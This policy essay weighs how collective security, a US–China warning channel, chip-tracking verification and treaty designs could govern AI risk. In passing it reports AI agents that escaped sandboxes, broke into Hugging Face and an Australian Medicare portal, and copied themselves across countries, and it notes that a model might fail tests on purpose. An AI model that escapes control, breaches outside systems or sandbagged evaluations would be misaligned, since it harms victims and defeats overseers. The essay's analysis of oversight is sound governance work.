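The United States rejected common control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. President Donald Trump had said the day before the United States would reject efforts to control AI as it tries to win the race with China, Borenstein reports.

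China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted shared governance, mainly through the UN, and a larger voice for developing countries. He argued that exclusive "small circles" force countries to take sides, slow technical progress everywhere and hold back smaller countries. He also thought they could endanger security by splitting the world into incompatible technical standards, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Without naming the United States, he accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He also encouraged countries to share open-source models. Sharing them suits China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, but it would give more people access to capable AI.

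Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international talks to be between governments and to proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A consensus rule would let Russia block decisions outside the Council, as it already can inside it.

France and Britain wanted common rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He compared the situation to the dawn of the atomic age. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments had to act because the companies themselves were saying that preventing a disaster should not be left to them. He also thought that people would get AI's full benefits only with regulation. Miliband promised to use Britain's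 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of safety standards.

### Agreement about danger and agreement about rules

The meeting showed more agreement that AI is dangerous than there had been a year earlier. At the Council's debate on 24 September 2025, Bengio had already said that this was "not a problem confined to a single nation's border", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In response, the American delegate completely rejected "centralized control" by international bodies. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideas that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and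 makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

In the remarks that news agencies reported in 2026, Kratsios objected mainly to the remedy. The US government was also discussing a way to notify Beijing of AI incidents, which suggests that it considered the danger real. The American position has changed before. In December 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States itself convened the Council's meeting on AI. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, found that the 2025 statement differed in tone from the American position at that meeting.

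Other governments raised very different dangers in the 2025 debate. Pakistan's defence minister described autonomous munitions in the country's recent fighting with India. Poland's president spoke of more than 100,000 cyber incidents in 2024 and blamed them mainly on Russia. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new technology. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, thought resilience was the only way forward. Russia repeated its view that the Council would duplicate the work of other UN bodies. The Stimson Center concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus to do more on AI.

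France chose the subject in 2026, and OpenAI's agents had already made it concrete. Interest in AI had also grown: 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly that week mentioned it, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But those speeches might have been about jobs, weapons or school textbooks, so the count doesn't show how much of that interest was in AGI threats.

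Members of a collective security system have to share a worry and also agree on which acts break the rules. The basic offence is fairly clear for war, but governments have barely started to define one for AI. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, which could be classed as an offence or as a responsible test done in a badly secured place. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is even harder to classify. Delangue and Fu think sharing models helps keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but someone who worries about a rogue system might see publishing the weights as the most dangerous step a company could take.

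Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons avoids this difficulty. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would only have to agree that this commitment also covers weapons designed with AI. But the ban addresses misuse. For a comparable rule against losing control of AI, governments would have to agree on how much testing is enough and who decides whether a model has passed.

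Two months after the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for rules of this kind. At a debate on 24 November, he called for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported that he wants states to create a global framework within a year. This looks very ambitious, given how far apart the permanent members were in September.

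### A threat without an aggressor

If a rogue system attacked hospitals in several countries, governments could blame the system, the company that built it or the state where the company is based, none of which is much like an invading army.

Governments could try to shut the AI system down, but it has no trade or diplomatic relations, so the usual tools of collective security, such as embargoes and expelling ambassadors, would not affect it. They can punish the developer, but the developer may have been careless rather than hostile, and the state involved may have known nothing about the system.

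The Council has sometimes punished a government for protecting someone dangerous. In October 1999, it demanded that the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden within a month or face sanctions. They did not, and the sanctions took effect that November. This approach could work against a government that knew about a rogue AI system and refused to let anyone stop it, but it makes less sense when the government had no more warning than anyone else.

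Every incident that Stanciuc describes involved an American company. The attack on Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had a part in an incident in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests. Bengio said that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them. But a prosecutor usually has to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. The closest analogy in ordinary law is a factory owner whose chemicals leak into a river. Courts fine him, make him pay compensation and order him to repair the plant, rather than treating him as an invader.

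Victims may also learn about an attack very late. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, nearly three months later. Because of that delay, a council of governments could have investigated and demanded changes, but not stopped the breach.

Real AI accidents make it easier for a state to pass off an attack as an accident. A state could break into a rival's power grid and then say that an experimental agent got loose. Few people would have believed this before 2026, but it is now plausible. Outsiders could test the claim only with access to the developer's records, and because the suspect would control the computers that hold them, a false AI accident could be harder to expose than the staged explosion in Manchuria. A victim might also mistake a real accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

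The Council's response to Ebola is therefore a better precedent for a loss of control than its response to the invasion of Kuwait. The Council treated the outbreak as a threat to everyone, without looking for a culprit, and asked governments to send help. But Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted help and could not have hidden thousands of deaths, whereas a company that has lost control of a valuable model has reasons to keep quiet. Its government might too, if the model is secret military work.

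### Whether the others could outweigh the host

Collective security works only if the members who keep the rules are much stronger than the one that breaks them. Epoch AI estimates that the United States accounts for 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China for about 10 per cent. As a rough test of this condition, the table shows how much of that computing power lies outside the country with the dangerous project.

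| Host of the dangerous project | Computing power elsewhere | Could the host veto Council action? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | Yes |
| China | About 90% | Yes |
| Russia, Britain or France | At least 82% | Yes |
| Any other country | At least 82% | No, but a friendly permanent member could |

The balance between the host country and the other members is worst in the most likely case, an American project. The United States has more than twice as much computing power as everyone else combined, and it also has a veto. The other members could easily outweigh a small host such as Belgium, but few people expect the first rogue AGI to emerge in such a country.

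The veto is hard to get around. Under the UN Charter, a country party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The General Assembly can take up a matter the Council has failed to deal with, but it can only recommend action.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of strength, because the industry depends on a few suppliers and this gives smaller countries some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and nearly all of those chips are packaged in Taiwan. In principle, the Netherlands and Taiwan could slow any country's AI industry within a year or two. But Taiwan relies on American help against China and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so it is hard to imagine either cutting off the United States.

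Sanctions would also be expensive for the countries imposing them. A government that boycotted American AI companies might deprive its own hospitals, banks and programmers of the tools they use every day. Kratsios's offer to share the technology with allies gives them more to lose from a boycott. Italy's opponents in 1935 avoided the sanctions most likely to work, even though they depended much less on Italy than most countries now depend on American software.

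This comparison assumes that the host government wants the project to continue, which it probably wouldn't in an accident. An American government that discovered a rogue system in Texas would have strong reasons to stop it, and its veto would be irrelevant because nobody would be trying to coerce it. Superior force matters when a government knowingly backs a reckless project, for example because it expects to win the race to AGI. In that case, the condition of superior force fails for the United States and is doubtful for China, which has nuclear weapons.

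Collective security could also fail in a way that Inis Claude never had to consider. If a rogue system has already spread around the world, states would have to overpower the system itself. Vermeer concluded that existing tools probably could not reliably remove it, so all 193 UN members might agree, contribute their share and still lose.

### Acting before the harm

Collective security traditionally begins with an attack, as when the UN Security Council responded to North Korea's invasion of South Korea. Such a response can save the victim, and the prospect of one may deter the next aggressor. Neither works well against a rogue AI system that could do irreversible harm, because there may be nobody left to rescue, and a developer who doesn't believe his model will escape has no reason to be deterred by the prospect of a response.

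Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, raised this problem in September. He told the Council that it could not wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also warned against regulating too much or too little.

The Charter allows the Security Council to respond to a threat to the peace before anyone has broken it. The Council did this in Resolution 1540, which ordered states to guard dangerous materials before any terrorist had exploded a nuclear bomb. Governments could take the same approach to AI by penalising a company for training a dangerous model without adequate security, whether or not the model escaped. Police already fine drivers for speeding past a school even if they hit nobody. The company would then have a reason to be careful before a disaster, which might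 put it out of business and close the courts.

But prevention requires predictions, which can be wrong. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. AI's dangers may be even harder to establish in advance. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. People who think developers must prove their systems are safe will see this as a reason to stop development now, while those who think governments must prove the systems are dangerous will want to wait.

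Altman put the burden of proof on developers when he said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. If governments wrote that principle into law, they could act once they found that the evidence was missing, which is much easier than predicting a catastrophe. Kratsios's refusal to constrain development suggests that the United States would put the burden on those who want to constrain it.

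Even when the Security Council agrees, it can be too slow. The coalition that liberated Kuwait took about six months after Iraq's invasion to start fighting, whereas a small model in Palisade's deliberately easy test copied itself across four countries in under three hours. If a loss of control ever happens that quickly, engineers at the AI company and its hosting firms will have to stop it, using powers that governments gave them beforehand. The Council could approve those powers in advance, but it would hardly have time to vote on each use.

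### Which dangers are indivisible

Collective security also needs indivisible peace, and whether AI meets that condition depends on the danger.

A contagious pathogen designed with AI's help best meets the condition that a threat to one country threatens all. Flaws in widely shared software also meet it until countries install the patch. The evidence for loss of control is incomplete, since nobody has shown a frontier model surviving a serious attempt to remove it, let alone doing worldwide harm. Governments that treated a distant laboratory's failure as their own problem today would be acting on a forecast. It may be a good forecast, but acting on it requires more trust in experts than responding to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait did.

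Repression, most battlefield errors and most job losses do not meet the condition. A government could care about these harms abroad for moral reasons, but it would not need to act on them to protect itself.

If one state came to dominate the world, every other state would lose its independence, so the one government whose cooperation the others need would have the least reason to give it. Delangue's concern about unequal access raises a similar difficulty. If the larger danger is that only a few countries have powerful AI, those countries benefit from the problem. Collective security assumes that members lose together, and it offers no way to take an advantage from the members who have it. Algeria's complaint about data centres calls instead for investment, or for bargaining over access to computing power.

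On loss of control, American interests are closer to those of other countries than the American speech suggested. The United States has the strongest AI companies and most of the chips, so it could argue much as the Canadian delegate did in 1924, when he called his country a fire-proof house to explain why it should not have to pay for others' fire insurance. But the July attack hit an American company, and a rogue system built in California would probably have more machines to run on in the United States than anywhere else.

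### The objection to calling AI a security matter

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe "securitization", in which leaders present a problem as a threat to survival. If the public accepts this description, it may also accept measures that it would normally reject, such as secrecy and emergency powers, and officials may have to explain themselves less. On this view, calling AI a security matter would change who makes the decisions even if it did not make AI safer.

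China made a version of this objection at the Council in November 2026, when Fu asked countries to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", erecting technological barriers and inciting confrontation between blocs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. China has its own reasons to object, since the United States restricts chip sales to it on security grounds. But smaller countries could make the same complaint about both powers. A government that can call any foreign AI project a threat to everyone has an excuse for sanctions, sabotage or an attack, though only strong states can act on it.

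The concern about secrecy is also well founded. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to keep their methods secret when they found weaknesses in cryptography, but similar secrecy could hide a loss of control. If officials classified the records of an escaped agent, researchers abroad could not learn from them, and a company might welcome the classification because it concealed bad security. Delangue instead proposes that companies share full agent records. Some parts of those records could help attackers, but publishing most of them after the flaws are fixed seems better than treating them all as state secrets.

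Finally, the Council gives five countries privileges that the rest lack. In the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies" with immense power over everyone else. Giving that job to the Council would put some of those countries in charge of it.

The main reply is that ordinary regulation mostly stops at the border. A government can set conditions for foreign companies that sell in its market, and for many products that is enough. A Japanese carmaker that wants to sell in France, for example, has to meet French safety rules. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one that was not on sale in Australia, so Australian product rules could not have covered it. If the danger arises during development, only the government of the country where the laboratory is located can inspect it.

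That is a good argument for international rules, but not necessarily for a security framework. Countries have common rules for airliners, which cross borders every day and kill people when they fail. A government can refuse landing rights to airlines it considers unsafe without treating poor maintenance as an act of aggression. In November, Guterres named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account.

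The aviation model fits AI less well in one respect: a country can remove most of the danger to its own airports by banning an unsafe airline, but it may still be attacked by a rogue AI system after banning the developer. So there is a case for treating a few AI dangers as security matters, in particular loss of control and contagious weapons, and leaving biased hiring programs, bad chatbots and lost jobs to ordinary law. A short list would also avoid the excessive breadth of the 2004 High-level Panel's definition.

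### Common security or a concert

Common security fits the current situation better than full collective security does. It requires only mutual restraint, so nobody has to identify an aggressor, overcome a veto or assemble a stronger coalition. For example, the United States and China could agree to keep dangerous models on well-guarded computers without promising to punish a third country or ending their competition in other areas. Altman made much the same case in September, when he reminded the Council that rival countries had come together before over powerful new technologies, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

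Common security would still require Washington and Beijing to believe that the dangers outweigh the advantage of racing, and to have some way of checking each other. Those requirements are hard to meet, but there are fewer of them than in Inis Claude's conditions for collective security. An agreement between the two governments also would not bind a company in Abu Dhabi or a criminal group with downloaded weights, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. Such an agreement can do less as dangerous systems take fewer resources to build.

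A concert of great powers could fill part of the gap. If the strongest states agreed on minimum standards, they could refuse to sell chips to anyone who ignored those standards, and few laboratories could do without the chips. Britain's plans for the G20 resemble a concert more than the Security Council. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a deal in 2027 and has said that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In his speech to the General Assembly, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" (NTB, *Burnham*).

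Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to take part. A group without them would include most of the world's large economies but less than a fifth of its new computing power. The same applies to an initiative by Norway and Finland for international control of AI, which more than 20 countries had joined by late September, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Such coalitions can agree on standards for the two leading countries to adopt later, but they can't make those countries' AI safe.

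A concert has its own drawbacks. The powerful members would write rules for countries that had no say, even though those countries would suffer just as much from a rogue system. And the Concert of Europe lasted only as long as it suited its members. The G20 is somewhat more representative, since it includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, but it decides by consensus, so a single determined member can block any agreement.

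The most workable arrangement for now is probably mutual restraint between the United States and China, along with a wider group that helps write the standards and applies them to everyone who buys advanced chips. This arrangement would borrow one idea from collective security, that members treat a loss of control anywhere as their own problem. It would not rely on a promise to punish a great power, which is the collective security promise that has failed most often.

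## What a shared framework would need: rules, checks and warnings

Even modest restraint between the United States and China would require both governments to agree on which AI systems to restrain and to have some way of noticing if the other side stopped complying. Each would also want to hear quickly when something went wrong. If other countries joined, some would need help supervising their own developers. Governments have begun some of this work at home but have done very little of it together.

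### Deciding which systems and events count

Lawmakers have mostly sorted AI models by how much computation went into training them, because computation is easy to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it by counting chips.

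But computation becomes a worse guide to danger every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, well below California's line. Governments could keep lowering the line, but the rules would then cover many harmless programs, such as weather models.

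Governments could instead set the threshold by what a model can do, using the common tests that Amodei proposed to the Security Council. For example, they might require stronger safeguards for any model that can copy itself to a well-defended server, however little computation it took to train. This is closer to what people are worried about, but a finished model may already be dangerous before anyone tests it, and one that can detect that it is being tested might fail on purpose. Governments would probably do best to use computation to decide which developers to inspect, and test results to decide what those developers must do.

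Somebody also has to update the thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an example treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, describes its own numbers as guesses and leaves most details to annexes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, members who can't reach consensus can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds majority, and the change binds everyone without a new treaty. An AI treaty would need a similarly quick procedure, because its numbers could be out of date before every parliament had ratified it. But a government that expects to lose such votes may refuse to join.

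Countries also need to agree on which events deserve a warning. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments assess whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on trade or travel. If at least two of these are true, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a similar procedure for AI, with eight criteria that officials would apply in sequence. The criteria cover large-scale manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials have to raise the alarm early enough for other countries to help contain the problem, so the criteria can't depend on people having died. California's law falls short because it counts a loss of control as a critical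 safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A rogue system that had spread to forty countries without hurting anyone might not qualify, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers.

Agreement about what is wrong doesn't guarantee a response, either. An essay on the legal website Just Security discusses sexual images of children produced by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. No country protects such material as free speech, so this was an easy case, but the global response still failed.

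In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. In late November 2026, Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a way of warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had discussed the idea over the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The two governments announced the agreement after the visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September.

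ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and had set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Readers used to the term's usual meaning might think the channel was only for machines far beyond human ability. The Chinese government's version uses "AI" instead. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

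Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline or requires anyone to report anything. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might help if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack.

Progress since then is hard to follow. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the dialogue had been launched. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would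 follow an alert. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. The description accompanied Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This agreement is a more exact model for AI than the Cold War hotline because it specified which events required a warning. An AI version could cover any agent that has left its developer's control and might reach the other country's computers.

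A channel also has to work during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. If engineers on both sides exchange test messages every month, they will at least know whom to call when a crisis comes.

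Governments will be most willing to send a warning when staying silent seems more dangerous than the embarrassment of admitting a failure. If an American agent is breaking into Chinese power stations, Washington has a strong reason to tell Beijing that it is an accident before Beijing retaliates. If the agent has only copied some files and nobody in China has noticed, a warning would reveal a security failure and perhaps a secret capability. Governments are therefore least likely to use the channel to report early, quiet incidents, which are the ones other countries could do the most about.

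### What the schemes would have done for Australia

Bengio, Altman and Amodei each proposed a wider reporting scheme to the Security Council, and Delangue asked for companies to disclose more afterwards. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI's warning came almost three months later.

| Scheme | What it could have changed in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
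| US–China channel | Nothing, because Australia is not a party |
| Bengio's common definition of an incident and shared way to report it | OpenAI would have known in August whether the breach counted and whom to tell |
| Altman's rapid reporting and classification, with secure channels | Security staff would have received the warning, instead of a public tip address |
| Amodei's notification system for incidents significant to global security | Possibly nothing, because the known harm was small |
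| Delangue's compulsory sharing of full agent records | Australian staff could have checked for themselves what the agent had read |

Xinhua reported that Amodei's system would cover incidents significant to global security. Such a high threshold spares governments from handling too many trivial reports, but it could exclude near misses. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and receive some protection from penalties. AI companies might report more openly under a similar arrangement, though it should not protect a company that kept ignoring the same fault.

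None of the schemes would have found the breach sooner, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it went back through its old records. At best, they would have cut most of the 38 days between OpenAI documenting the breach in August and the prime minister's office learning of it. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days begin when the company learns of it, so a company that doesn't look for breaches has no deadline. Any duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents, preferably while they are running.

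The rules for nuclear accidents offer one model for getting a report to the right country. Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a state where an accident happens to notify any other country the radiation may affect. Under an AI equivalent, OpenAI would tell the US government, which would tell the Australian government. The warning would then carry a government's authority, but officials might decide to keep the matter secret, so it would be safer to let the company warn the victim directly as well.

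### Checking a training run

A warning system relies on people reporting their own failures, and verification is meant to catch those who don't. According to Just Security, there is no credible way to check what companies claim about their models' capabilities, training runs or safety measures. Most proposals for filling this gap start with chips, because chips are physical objects and a large training run needs many of them.

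Suppose a treaty makes governments declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. Using 100,000 chips would cut the time to 29 days and draw around 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but a project on this scale would still be hard to hide.

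Inspectors would start by tracing where the chips go. Officials in Taiwan could record each chip's serial number during packaging. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, adds that sellers and buyers would have to report their transactions. Customs and financial records could then expose undeclared shipments.

The inspectors would also look for data centres from a distance. Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity records show unusually heavy use. If a warehouse draws as much power as a city and its owner has declared no chips, the inspectors should visit it.

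During a visit, inspectors would compare the chips with the register. They wouldn't need to check them all. If 5 per cent of the registered chips are missing and an inspector checks 100 serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one of those chips is missing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. If 1 per cent are missing, the chance is 63 per cent.

Checking what the chips have been used for is harder. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep enough records to show how the training produced that snapshot. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether they got the same result. Engineers would first have to design chips whose records a dishonest owner couldn't alter. *New AI safety treaty paper out* also makes its proposal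 for chip-tracking hardware conditional on further research.

Finally, the inspectors would test the finished model and the security around it. A country will probably object less to international inspectors than to a rival's officials inspecting its best laboratory. It will still worry about leaks, and with reason, because stolen model weights would create the kind of danger the inspections are meant to prevent.

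The chemical industry has accepted something comparable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary factories that make or use chemicals with both peaceful and military purposes, and companies have found ways to protect their trade secrets. Its treaty also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Routine inspections may be more useful because they don't depend on a cautious government to request them.

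### What the checks would miss

Companies have already bought millions of chips that no international register tracks, and smugglers have moved some of them past export controls. A developer might split a training run among many small sites, although the slow connections between them would make it less efficient. Another could declare that a data centre is used only to answer customers' questions, then secretly train a model there at night.

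A state can exploit a system that checks only what the state declares, as Iraq did before 1991. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. Governments later agreed on wider powers for inspectors, but each state can choose whether to accept them.

Even if every chip stayed in place, more efficient training would allow fewer chips to produce the same model, so inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller clusters. Chip counts are also of little use against someone who downloads an open-weight model and skips the expensive training.

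Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a much stricter treaty, with an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce bans on large-scale training and some research. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from benign work. A model for designing medicines and a model for designing weapons may run on the same chips and use similar code. A ban on both would be easier to enforce, but it would also give up useful medicines.

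Chip inspections would also have missed both of OpenAI's accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI does not hide its training runs, so an inspector could have matched every chip with the register and found nothing wrong. The faults were in its sandboxes and monitoring, and a security audit might have found them. A framework against loss of control therefore needs inspectors who understand how laboratories work from day to day, and such people are scarce.

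### Help, and a reason to join

Some governments would follow the rules but lack the means. Their ministries may have three engineers and no access to a frontier model, and even rich countries have trouble hiring experts who could earn several times as much at an AI company. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson describes governments and international organisations as struggling to keep up with AI's progress.

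*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, proposes an international agency to help governments build this capacity. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reports and give countries a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. The essay suggests building on the network of national AI institutes, which is already developing shared ways to measure and evaluate models. A small country could then use the results of a British or Japanese test without repeating it.

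This help is the cheapest part of the framework and probably the least controversial. The committee behind Resolution 1540 already arranges similar help with dangerous materials. But such help works only for governments that want to be careful.

Countries without frontier laboratories also need a reason to accept inspections and restrictions. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres demanded worldwide controls and called for access for the billions of people AI has left out, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Singapore essay warns that AI will deepen existing gaps in computing power, talent and bargaining power unless governments act.

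The Montreal Protocol combined a reward with a penalty. Rich members paid for poorer ones to replace the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. Members of an AI treaty could similarly offer countries that joined cheap access to good models for their hospitals and schools, and keep advanced chips from countries that refused inspections.

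The form of the reward matters, though. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons, but the same technology can bring them closer to building them. Before the treaty, Canada had supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear explosion in 1974. Giving every member a cluster of chips and the weights of a frontier AI model would create more places where somebody could lose control of the model. Letting members use the model over the internet avoids most of this risk, because it stays on guarded computers. But the supplier can then cut a country off, and governments that worry about dependence on America or China may prefer the chips.

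### Who has to belong

The Center on International Cooperation describes three kinds of cooperation under way in September 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal, and UN processes open to everyone. It suggests they might eventually come together in the UN. In the meantime, they cover very different parts of the problem.

| Membership | Share of new AI computing power since 2022 | Main gap today | Main gap as capability spreads |
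|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | All of it, on paper | Weak rules, if everyone must agree to them | Members that sign but can't or won't comply |
| United States and China | About 82% | Downloaded models and a few other laboratories | Most of the world's developers |
| A coalition that includes the United States but not China | 72–90% | Chinese laboratories, including the maker of the best open-weight model | The same, plus every other country outside |
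| A coalition without either | Less than 18% | Nearly all frontier training | Frontier training, plus every other country outside |

An agreement between the United States and China provides the most safety with the fewest signatories, but only while few others can build a dangerous system. Suppose five American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. An agreement that cut each developer's risk to 1 per cent would lower that chance to about 5 per cent.

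Now suppose that twenty developers in other countries catch up, each with a 5 per cent risk. The total would be 72 per cent without the bargain and still 66 per cent with it. The five original developers are as careful as before, but most of the risk now comes from the newcomers. If the two powers got the newcomers to follow the same rules, perhaps by refusing to sell chips to any that didn't, the total would fall to 22 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that the developers fail independently, but they show why a bargain between two states has to expand to include other countries, and why it is better to start expanding it before the newcomers catch up.

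A coalition of democracies would be easier to assemble. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside audits of frontier models and for governments to have the power to block dangerous ones, as they ground unsafe aircraft. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* praises him for conceding that transparency isn't enough, but finds the international half of his plan weak. It argues that if the risks are as large as he believes, the rules can't apply only within one group of democracies. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance, and wants the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks to have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards.

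If a framework includes every country, almost 200 governments negotiating by consensus will tend to agree on whatever the most reluctant one accepts. For a weakest-link good, a strict rule that leaves out one capable country can fail as badly as a weak rule that includes it. A small group of countries could instead start with strict rules and let others join on the same terms, offering help and access to chips to those that do.

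### The main designs

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that countries would build in two steps. They would first agree on general principles and institutions, then add protocols with detailed obligations. The treaty's aims would be to spread AI's benefits, deal with its global risks, and make decisions about advanced AI effective and legitimate. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, contrast this method with separate treaties that each govern one issue.

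Signing a framework convention first and adding specific rules later can work quickly or hardly at all. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. They signed one on climate change in 1992, and the world now emits far more carbon dioxide than it did then. The ozone negotiators had to deal with only a few manufacturers, who could make substitutes. Only a few companies lead AI development too, but they have no substitute for a more capable model that a government trying to win a race would accept.

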